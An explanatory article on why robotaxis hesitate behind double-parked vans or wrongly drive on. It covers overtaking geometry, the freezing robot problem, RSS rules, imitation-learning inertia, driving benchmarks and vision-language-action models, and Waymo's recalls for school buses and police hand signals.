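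At 30 mph, a two-second margin leaves the oncoming car 27 metres away when the passing car gets back into its lane. That is less than half the distance the Uniform Vehicle Code requires for ordinary overtaking, where the driver must return before coming within 200 feet (61 metres) of an approaching vehicle. Applying that standard here would raise the total to about 183 metres.

### Seeing past the truck

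The self-driving car must also be able to see that much road, and the truck blocks its view. Suppose each lane is 3.3 metres wide, with a truck 2.5 metres wide in the middle of one and an oncoming car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the other. A roof sensor on the truck's centre line, 12.5 metres behind the truck, can see any part of the oncoming car only when that car is within about 42 metres. The pass needs 149 metres, so more than two-thirds of that distance is out of sight.

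Stopping closer makes the view worse. With the front bumper 2.5 metres from the truck, the visible distance falls to about 17 metres, and from 20 metres back it rises to about 76. But a car that stops further back must travel further in the oncoming lane, and other drivers may pull into the space ahead of it.

Human drivers solve this by edging out, because a small move sideways lets them see much further. If the sensor moves half a metre to the left, it can see 62 metres, and if it moves a full metre, it can see 160, which is just enough. The car would have to go slightly further out than that, because it rolls forward as it moves sideways. It has only 75 centimetres of lane on its left, so part of its body must cross the line. If the planner never allows this, the car cannot see far enough to tell whether going around is safe. Allowing a small, slow encroachment lets the car look before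 committing, and also shows oncoming drivers that it is trying to pull out.

Video from other vehicles could help. *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (Pinto, Dutra and Fonseca, 2023) describes a "see-through" system that streams video between vehicles so that a driver can see past a truck. The other vehicle needs suitable equipment, which few double-parked vans are likely to carry. The paper also mentions research that looks for paths on which the car would avoid a collision even if a hidden road user were trying to hit it. Such a path is also safe against ordinary drivers with the same abilities, but it usually needs more room than they would require. Developers have little data for judging how much caution is enough. Pinto and colleagues found no real-world dataset devoted to overtaking, because the manoeuvre is risky, and built a synthetic one.

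### Abandoning a pass

After the car pulls out, it may detect a new hazard, such as an oncoming vehicle turning in from a side street. *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to choose repeatedly between following, overtaking and aborting, based on the car's speed and position in the road and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. A conventional planner then calculates the steering and speed for the chosen action.

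The network trained in simulation on 1,000 random versions of a two-lane road with a vehicle ahead and another coming the other way. It received a reward for getting closer to its goal and a large bonus for finishing in the correct lane, with a large penalty for crashing and a small one for changing lanes often. Malayjerdi and colleagues report fewer collisions in simulation than with a rule-based method, and they also ran the system on a small automated shuttle in Tallinn. The scenes are simpler than a city street, which adds cyclists, pedestrians and a queue of traffic behind the car.

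To abort, the car also has to discover any problem in the first half of the manoeuvre, when it has covered only a fifth of the distance. Three seconds into the pass described above, with another 3.6 seconds needed to complete it, the car has travelled less than 7 metres and is moving at 4.5 metres per second. If it then braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would stop with its nose level with the back of the truck. After that it can retreat only by reversing, perhaps into a space that the next car has already filled.

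A car that stops partway through a pass can block traffic in both directions. A planner that pulls out on weak evidence and relies on aborting would therefore cause more obstruction than one that waits. Aborting works better as a safeguard against rare surprises.

### The freezing robot problem

So far, we have assumed that the oncoming driver will keep going at 30 mph no matter what. In busy traffic, this assumption can leave a self-driving car with no acceptable path, even though it seems safe. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010), a paper about robots moving through crowds, calls this the freezing robot problem.

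Trautman and Krause considered a robot whose planner forecasts where each person will walk. The forecasts become less certain the further ahead they extend, until the places where people might be cover all the space in front of the robot. Every path then looks too dangerous, and the robot stops or takes a strange detour. They argued that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not solve the problem in a dense crowd. People get through crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass. A planner that forecasts each person separately, as if the robot were not there, leaves out the movement that would create the gap.

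The same thing happens on a street with steady oncoming traffic. A car that needs 149 metres of clear road needs a gap of about 11.1 seconds in traffic moving at 30 mph. If oncoming cars arrive at random, *h* seconds apart on average, and the required gap is *g* seconds, the average wait for a large enough gap is

*h* × (e^(*g*/*h*) − *g*/*h* − 1).

The wait for a gap averages 21 seconds when a car comes every six seconds, 107 seconds when one comes every three, and more than eight minutes when one comes every two. Real waits may be shorter, because traffic lights bunch cars together and leave longer gaps between the bunches. But the wait still grows far faster than the traffic does, so a planner that works well on a quiet street can get stuck on a busy one.

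Trautman and Krause addressed this problem by forecasting the movements of the people and the robot together. Their model, interacting Gaussian processes, reduces the probability of any combination of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close, so the forecast includes people making room. In a follow-up study in a university cafeteria, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) found that a planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. Modelling cooperation therefore made the robot safer as well as less hesitant, at least among pedestrians who could easily step aside.

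Pinto and colleagues describe a related approach for cars that accounts for how a self-driving car's actions affect what other drivers do. It models the human driver as someone who plans well for goals that the system infers from observed driving. A car with such a model could start to edge out, predict that the oncoming driver will slow down, and use that prediction in deciding whether to continue.

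On the busy street, the wait is much shorter if the oncoming driver brakes gently. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes the driver from 30 mph to about 15 during the pass, so the self-driving car needs about 113 metres of clear road instead of 149 to keep the same two-second margin. With an oncoming car every three seconds, the average wait drops from 107 seconds to 39.

The oncoming driver may not slow down, perhaps because they are looking at a phone or think the robotaxi should have waited. If the robotaxi pulls out with 113 metres available and the oncoming car continues at 30 mph, the two meet after 6.3 seconds, just before the robotaxi is back in its lane. A careful planner would therefore test for cooperation, perhaps by edging out and committing to the pass only once the other car is slowing. The robotaxi has about three seconds to do this before it can no longer easily return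 to its lane. If it waits for unmistakable evidence, it may freeze again.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, also centers on how much a car may expect of other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the rules. RSS assumes that other drivers behave reasonably within stated limits, including how long they take to react and how hard they will brake. A car that follows the rules should never cause a collision, but it could still be in one that someone else causes.

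The most relevant rule here is the safe distance between two vehicles driving towards each other. For a vehicle with speed *v*, response time *ρ*, greatest acceleration *a* during that time and braking *b* afterwards, the stopping distance is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the safe distance between a passing car and an oncoming one is the sum of the distances each needs to stop. RSS requires the passing car to brake harder than the oncoming car because it is in the wrong lane.

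For illustration, suppose both cars take one second to respond and accelerate at up to 1.5 metres per second squared during that time. The oncoming car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the passing car at 4. At the end of the pass, with the oncoming car doing 30 mph and the passing car about 22, the RSS safe distance is roughly 78 metres. The two-second margin leaves 27 metres. Keeping to the RSS distance throughout would require about 200 metres of clear road at the start and, on the street with an oncoming car every three seconds, an average wait of about seven minutes. Other values would give a shorter wait. Even so, RSS leaves few options on a busy street for a car that has to use the oncoming lane, because the car may count on an oncoming driver's braking to prevent a crash but may not pull out too close and rely on that braking to complete the pass.

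Two of its other rules apply to the manoeuvre. Right of way is "given, not taken", so a car must not insist on its priority when another driver fails to respect it. Where the view is limited, a car must allow for hidden road users who behave reasonably, such as a pedestrian who walks out from in front of the truck at normal speed. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 22 mph but less than 5 metres from 11 mph. The shorter stopping distance favours the slow pass in the table, although that pass exposes the car to oncoming traffic for longer.

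The RSS safety rules limit how a car may drive but don't determine when it should go. A car complies with every distance rule for as long as it stays stopped behind a van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted driving to be useful as well as safe, but the company has to decide how close to the limits its cars should drive.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025, Waymo changed how its cars make that decision. The cars had been known for extreme politeness, and Bindley called the early ones "deferential" in a radio interview, WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Her article says they would wait for the other driver when both reached a stop sign together, and would let in anyone trying to get around a left-turning car. Such politeness is also a form of the freezing robot problem, since drivers who know that a car will always give way have less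 reason to make room for it.

Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He described the cars' choices as common-sense decisions that involve trade-offs. In his delivery-truck example, at least, Waymo put keeping traffic moving ahead of obeying the painted line.

The clearest gain Bindley reports is for passengers. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they were not agile enough. By the end of 2025, she thought they got around as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better. She also noticed that they drove closer to other cars than a human would, sometimes close enough to startle her.

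People outside the cars were less comfortable. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel in September when they changed lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. Marc Schreiber had just cleared the front of a Waymo on a pedestrian crossing when it began to accelerate. Bindley also describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop completely.

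These are a few anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. Some, such as an illegal U-turn in San Bruno that did nothing to clear a blocked lane, may have been errors rather than results of the new policy. But pedestrians and other drivers had learned to expect a Waymo to hang back, and they got no warning when a software change altered that behavior.

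Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and 100 million driverless miles across five cities. This is strong evidence about its driving as a whole, but it doesn't show whether making the cars more assertive was worthwhile. The figures combine the assertive months with the cautious years before them, and they leave out blocked streets and frightened pedestrians. A useful comparison would give the crash rate and the number of blocked lanes in the same neighbourhoods before and after the update. When cars are more willing to pass stopped vehicles, it also becomes more important that they recognise the ones they must never pass. Waymo later had to recall its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

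The law has changed since Bindley's article. When police in San Bruno pulled over the Waymo that had made the U-turn, they could not issue a citation because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers who observe an alleged traffic violation have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must do, the Miami Herald reports. An officer who reads section 21460 literally could issue a notice for a Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to get around a van, but would have a much weaker case against one that stays behind the van and holds up traffic.

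## Why systems trained on human driving can also stay stopped

A planner that follows ranked rules can wait behind a van forever. An obvious alternative is to train a network on recordings of human driving so that it learns to go around, as people do. Networks trained this way can also get stuck, but for a different reason.

### The inertia problem

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers record what a driver could see and what the driver did at each instant. They then train a network to produce the same steering, throttle and braking from the same input, so they don't have to write a rule about double-parked vans.

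Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested behavior cloning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Some of the trained cars stopped and never set off again. Human bad habits cannot explain this, because the demonstrations came from an automated driver with perfect knowledge of the simulated town.

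Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. A car that is stationary at one instant is nearly always stationary at the next, so the network learns to treat low speed as a reason not to accelerate. Suppose stops last five seconds on average and the data has ten frames a second. Then 98% of stationary frames are followed by another stationary frame, and a network that always predicts "stay" for a stationary car is right 98% of the time but never moves off. During a 30-second red light, "stay" is right in 299 of 300 frames, so learning to read the light would improve the network's accuracy during that stop by only a third of a percentage point.

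The network might instead learn, correctly, that a stationary car has a 2% chance of moving in any given frame. But it still has to output one action. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to minimise the absolute error, which is lowest when the network outputs the median. The median throttle in those frames is zero, so the car stays stopped. If the network chose at random, with a 2% chance of moving in each frame, the car would set off after five seconds on average, whatever colour the light was.

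Codevilla and colleagues compared systems trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and measured the share of test drives that ended with the car making no attempt to move for at least eight seconds. That share rose with the amount of data, and most of the best overall results came from ten hours. Extra hours mostly repeat common behaviour, so the variety in the data grows more slowly than its volume.

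Their remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes it to notice things like free space and traffic lights, and to rely less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of test drives that the car completed, averaged over three runs:

| Traffic | Familiar town, without remedy | Familiar town, with remedy | New town and weather, without remedy | New town and weather, with remedy |
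|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The gain was largest on empty streets in the new town and negligible in regular traffic there. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues say the remedy is "not a final solution". The remedy may help least behind a van, because a picture of rear doors a few metres ahead is good evidence that the car is stopped.

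### Causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a network bases an action on something that accompanies it rather than on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light without detecting pedestrians. It then fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the network has braked. If engineers mask the dashboard during training, the same network drives well.

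More information can therefore produce worse driving. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the simulated streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that did not, but when the two networks drove, it covered little more than half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other. This is a problem for a car stopped behind a van, because the car needs some memory to determine how long the van has been there.

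de Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network under many hypotheses about which inputs matter. With *n* inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2^*n* hypotheses. The network then drives under different hypotheses, and the researchers keep those that earn the best results. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagree most. This took orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into. But their testbeds were simple control tasks and Atari games. On a street, a network driving under a wrong hypothesis could hurt someone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids that risk with a method that discourages the network from copying its own previous action and needs no driving during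 training.

Cars still got stuck in simulation in two 2026 papers. The network in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* produces a planned path and a separate brake command. On 26 of the 42 test routes where the car got stuck, the brake command held it still while the planned path had it moving, mostly at 2 to 3.5 metres per second. In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, a baseline network repeatedly slowed down at an obstacle and did not resume driving. With a different form of pretraining, the network completed three routes on which it had run out of time, including one with a parked obstacle at night. Each paper's result comes from a single run.

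### Why recordings contain few passes

Even a large collection of recordings contains little of the behaviour a blocked car needs. Suppose a driver is stopped for six minutes in every hour and passes one double-parked vehicle every ten hours. If the pass takes 6.6 seconds, as in the earlier calculation, ten hours of recording contain 3,600 seconds of being stopped and 6.6 seconds of passing, a ratio of about 545 to 1. The decision to set off takes perhaps one of those 6.6 seconds.

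Good drivers make the shortage worse because they often see the van early and move over without stopping, so the recordings rarely show anyone starting from rest behind one. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for a related situation, a moving car approaching a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset. In a larger collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, they found 273 moments with a stationary object roughly ahead, but most were cars parked at the kerb that required no braking.

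One response is to collect the missing cases deliberately. Waymo has released a dataset of rare situations for end-to-end driving. *DriveFoundry* (Xiaomi EV, 2026), a paper from the electric-car business of the Chinese company Xiaomi, goes further and describes a cycle in which engineers find the model's failures, correct the labels or add missing ones, and retrain on the corrections mixed with older data. Recordings still cannot show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

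Simulation can produce as many parked vans as engineers want, but models learn new mistakes when the scenes vary too little. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a scene in the CARLA simulator in which a parked vehicle pulls out as the car approaches. The model learned to slow down before the vehicle moved. Because the simulator times the parked vehicle's move by the approaching car's speed, braking early delayed the move and created a situation that was absent from the model's training data. Once the car was within six metres of the parked vehicle, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

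Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training in simulation that Malayjerdi and colleagues used for overtaking, addresses inertia more directly, because a car that stays behind the van gets no reward for progress. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, which trains models this way so that training reflects the consequences of their own braking and steering. The outcome depends on what the designers reward. Xiaomi EV compared versions of a model called Qwen-Drive-1.0 with and without reinforcement learning. The version with it left the road in 12% of simulated scenarios, compared with 24% for the other, but it also made less progress, 48% compared with 54%.

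### Results on simulated obstacles

The most common test of such systems is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA covering 44 kinds of situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains the scoring. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that gets stuck halfway scores 50, and one that hits a vehicle but finishes scores 60. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without an infraction.

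Parts of the test are lenient towards hesitant cars. The usual protocol leaves slow driving out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the test's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. This is because the test scores comfort second by second, and a stationary car has a perfectly smooth ride. Scoring comfort per metre driven instead cut the correlation to 0.06.

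Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a program that ignored every sensor, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset it scored 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD, two well-known driving networks. The test's own controller had often overridden the networks' steering and steered towards the route instead. Without this override, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed.

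Newer systems do much better. One scored 97.8% on Bench2Drive's overtaking routes. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied a method that scores possible speeds for risks such as collision instead of copying the demonstrator's speed. The method raised UniAD's overtaking score by 31.1 points but lowered the newer system's from 97.8% to 77.8%.

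*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving network unchanged and adds separately programmed skills, including one for getting past obstacles. A small vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, suggests when to use each skill. The obstacle skill plans a path around the obstruction and back into the lane, and it controls the car until the car has returned, even if the language model stops suggesting it. On Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 67% to 89% for a network called SimLingo and from 75% to 93% for another called AutoMoT. Huang and colleagues had refined the skills using records from the same benchmark, so the routes they kept aside are a fairer test. On those routes, AutoMoT's driving score doubled, but only from 25 to 52.

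High scores can also reflect familiarity with the simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs 100 familiar routes with versions that each contain an unfamiliar change. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. Turning parked vehicles to unusual angles lowered performance noticeably, but large obstacles of unfamiliar kinds were much harder. On routes with those obstacles, the four best models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 on a measure combining driving score and success.

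In another test, researchers removed the traffic cones from roadworks but left the large warning sign, and the score of a model called PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, even though it received the exact position of every object. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane. Models also drove into completely blocked roads instead of stopping and waiting. The same training can therefore produce cars that drive into obstacles as well as cars that stay behind a van they should pass.

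Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real driving. Cercola and colleagues found that results may not even carry over from one simulator to another. Their detector for obstacles in the car's path worked at new locations in CARLA but failed in a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. After they refitted it there, it could tell vehicles from empty road but still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle blocking the lane from one moving ahead of the car.

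### Models that state their reasons

Developers of the newest driving models hope that a network trained on huge amounts of text and images has learned what a delivery van is for, and can apply that knowledge to scenes missing from the driving data. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short explanation and produce a path. NVIDIA's line began with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), whose developers also tested it on a vehicle. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter component that generates the path. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of its six proposed paths was on average 0.91 metres from the one the driver took over 6.4 seconds. However, the best path was identified by comparing all six with the driver's, and a car on the road has to choose one without that comparison.

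Xiaomi EV's model, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, divides the work into describing the scene, working out what matters in it, proposing actions, predicting their visible consequences and scoring them. It passes most of this information along as numbers instead of written sentences, and does the extra reasoning only when it expects a benefit. Xiaomi EV compared it with the Alpamayo models in 1,607 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator:

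| Model | Parameters | Close encounters | Close encounters at fault | Left the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 9.8 billion | 20.7% | 5.9% | 19.9% | 59.0% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 21.9% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 64.3% |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 | 9 billion | 19.1% | 5.4% | 9.8% | 62.6% |

Xiaomi's model had slightly fewer close encounters than Alpamayo 2 Super but made less progress. All three left the road far too often for a driverless taxi.

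Another Xiaomi EV experiment is more relevant to the double-parked van. It used 200 short clips in which the model had to decide whether to go around a stationary vehicle. Some scenes looked similar but had opposite correct answers, such as a truck unloading at the roadside and a queue of cars at night. Without the causal reasoning step, the model often confused queued traffic with a disabled vehicle. It passed 45.5% of the clips without the step and 73.5% with it. Both versions had received 20,000 new training examples, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement. This is the best evidence here that reasoning helps with this problem, but the model still failed 53 of the 200 clips. The test also only checked a six-second plan against a recording, so other traffic could not respond. Xiaomi EV's road test showed that the system could run ten times a second in a real vehicle, but it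 did not show that the system could get past a double-parked van.

### What common sense leaves unsolved

A model can describe an obstacle correctly and still plan to drive into it. Cercola and colleagues placed stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, and 58% of its planned paths ran into them. The model had detected the obstacles, since a simple detector could read their presence from its internal data almost without error. But its planned speed depended mostly on how fast it had been going. Removing the record of its recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This looks related to the inertia problem, because copying past speed also keeps a stopped car stopped.

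The model's stated reasons had little effect on its plan. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 41 centimetres. An engineer reading those explanations would expect the car to stop. The model was able to brake, since guiding its path generator with the obstacle's exact position reduced collisions from 13 to none in 24 simulated encounters. This guidance makes a car stop but would not get it around a van. All of these hazards were simulated, and in ordinary recorded scenes only 2.5% of the planned paths touched an object.

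Explanations can also be wrong. In a blind review run by Xiaomi EV, people passed 84% of the explanations from the company's own model and 79% of those from Alpamayo 2 Super. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests, SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, often described a nonexistent car or cyclist when it came up behind people walking in the road. It collided in 87% of those tests. Its success rate also fell more on unfamiliar routes than that of any other model driving from cameras or lidar, which suggests that general knowledge of images and text is not enough by itself.

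Reasoning also takes time, and delay makes driving worse. In *SWIFT* (2026), a driving network's Bench2Drive score fell from 75.6 when its commands took effect 0.1 seconds late to 50.2 at 0.5 seconds and 11.3 at 1 second. Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce each new plan in Cercola and colleagues' experiments. General-purpose models are slower still. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and it took almost five minutes, an average of about 1 mph. Two of the other models correctly explained their mistakes afterwards but then drove much as before.

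Common sense has therefore helped more with judging whether a vehicle will stay stopped than with driving around it. That may still be useful on a blocked street, because while the car is stopped behind the van, it can take 2.3 seconds to judge whether the van is parked and the delay hardly matters. Once the car is in the oncoming lane, a vehicle approaching at 30 mph covers 31 metres in that time, so a faster system has to control the pass.

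## Police signals, school buses, closed lanes and other unusual situations

A robotaxi's usual mistake behind a double-parked van is to stay where it is. In several other unusual situations, Waymo's cars have driven on when they should have stopped or stayed stopped. Recall notices are the best source on these cases. In a recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the car may drive. The company writes the notice, including the explanation of what went wrong.

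Waymo filed five recalls of this kind between December 2025 and November 2026. Details of the latest two come from Rivers and The Straits Times.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update finished in November 2025; NHTSA is investigating whether it worked |
| 26E026 | Drove into floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on when and where the cars drive; permanent remedy still in development in May |
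| 26E035 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update finished in June 2026; similar incidents since October |
| 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No software remedy yet; cars kept off freeways |
| 26E087 | Moved off against an officer's signal | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November 2026 |

In three of the five cases (the school buses, the floodwater and the officer), the car detected what mattered and at first responded to it, so better sensors alone would probably not have prevented those errors.

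### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account of recall 26E087 comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of Waymo's filing, though The Straits Times gives the same outline.

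Losing sight of the officer for a moment was enough to make the car disregard an order that was still in force. AutoSpies infers that the car forgot the instruction. The software may have treated a hand signal as binding only while the cameras could detect it, or it may have kept the signal on record but given more weight to the clear intersection.

Self-driving cars routinely keep track of hidden objects. If a cyclist passes behind a parked truck, the software can estimate where the cyclist is from their last known speed and direction. An instruction has no speed or direction, so the software has to estimate whether it still applies. Suppose an officer holds a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and the hold is equally likely to end at any moment. The probability that it is still in force after *t* seconds without a view of the officer is

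e^(−*t*/40).

That is 93% after three seconds, 78% after ten and 5% after two minutes, so a short interruption should change almost nothing. In the May crash, the vehicles that hid the officer were crossing in front of the Waymo, which was also evidence that the order still stood.

A safer rule would keep the car stopped until it detects a definite release, such as a wave. If the officer waves while out of view, the car loses a few seconds. But an officer may also leave without waving, and the car would then keep waiting at an intersection that nobody is directing. The engineers still have to choose how long the car should follow an instruction after it last detects the person who gave it.

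The other vehicle was also out of view until it emerged. Under the RSS rules described earlier, a car with a limited view must allow for road users it cannot detect. An officer standing in the intersection can often see behind the obstruction, so the car has good reason to follow the officer's signal even when the road appears clear.

Waymo began installing the update in mid-September and finished 26 weeks after the crash. A month of use is too short to judge the update, since few intersections have an officer directing traffic on any given day. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan raises two harder cases. Someone other than a police officer may wave a car through a red light, or an officer may direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. The second case has become more likely now that Waymo keeps its cars off freeways.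 The car would then have to either leave its operational design domain or block the detour.

### School buses and the rule against getting in the way

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In autumn 2025, Waymos repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

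Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves two rules that are each sensible. One keeps the car stopped for a school bus. The other keeps it from obstructing priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The rules came into conflict as follows:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
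3. The rule against obstructing priority vehicles called for the car to move.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The rule against obstruction was not new, and Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify cars waiting for school buses as obstructions. It may have predicted, for instance, that the bus was about to pull out, although Waymo's filing does not give that detail.

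The planning rules therefore had a fault that did no harm until another part of the software changed. Engineers who tested the new predictions only for accuracy could have missed it. Wrongly predicting whether a bus is about to move matters little in most traffic, but here it triggered a rule that overrode the stop.

The software also has many chances to make this error while the car waits for a bus. Suppose it checks once a second whether the car is in the way, the bus loads for 30 seconds, and a single false alarm is enough to send the car past. If the checks are independent, the car wrongly sets off in 0.3% of encounters when one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and in 26% when one in 100 does. These figures are invented, but they show why an error rate that looks small can be far too high for a car that has to stay stopped.

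The filing suggests that the violations happened because the cars drove past the buses to get out of their way, not because Waymo was making its cars more assertive in 2025.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

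The update made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way, and included other improvements around school buses. Waymo doesn't mention correcting the predictions in its description of the remedy, so the software may still conclude that the car is in the way but no longer act on it.

### Violations after the update

The fault that Waymo described probably caused only some of the violations. By 1 December 2025, Austin's school district alone had recorded 20 citations since the start of the school year, CBS News reports, but Waymo linked only 12 violations in total to the fault. Atlanta's public schools had counted six incidents since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and any before the August release must have had another cause.

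The incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation also seems to differ from the pattern in Waymo's filing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo that approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car crossed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the bus may have hidden it from the car until the turn. If so, the software may not have recognised that the bus was letting students off, in which case changing the order of priorities would not have helped.

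On 20 November, three days after Waymo finished the update, the Austin district asked the company to stop driving near its school buses during loading hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, noting that the district's letter listed 19 incidents. According to the district, Waymo refused to suspend service. However, Waymo did restrict its operations over floods and freeway closures. Loading hours are predictable, but they fall in the morning and afternoon, when many people want a taxi.

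Violations continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks. The rate may have fallen, though those eight weeks included the winter holidays. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, describes the violation on 12 January. It followed a remote assistant's mistake, and five human drivers also passed the same bus.

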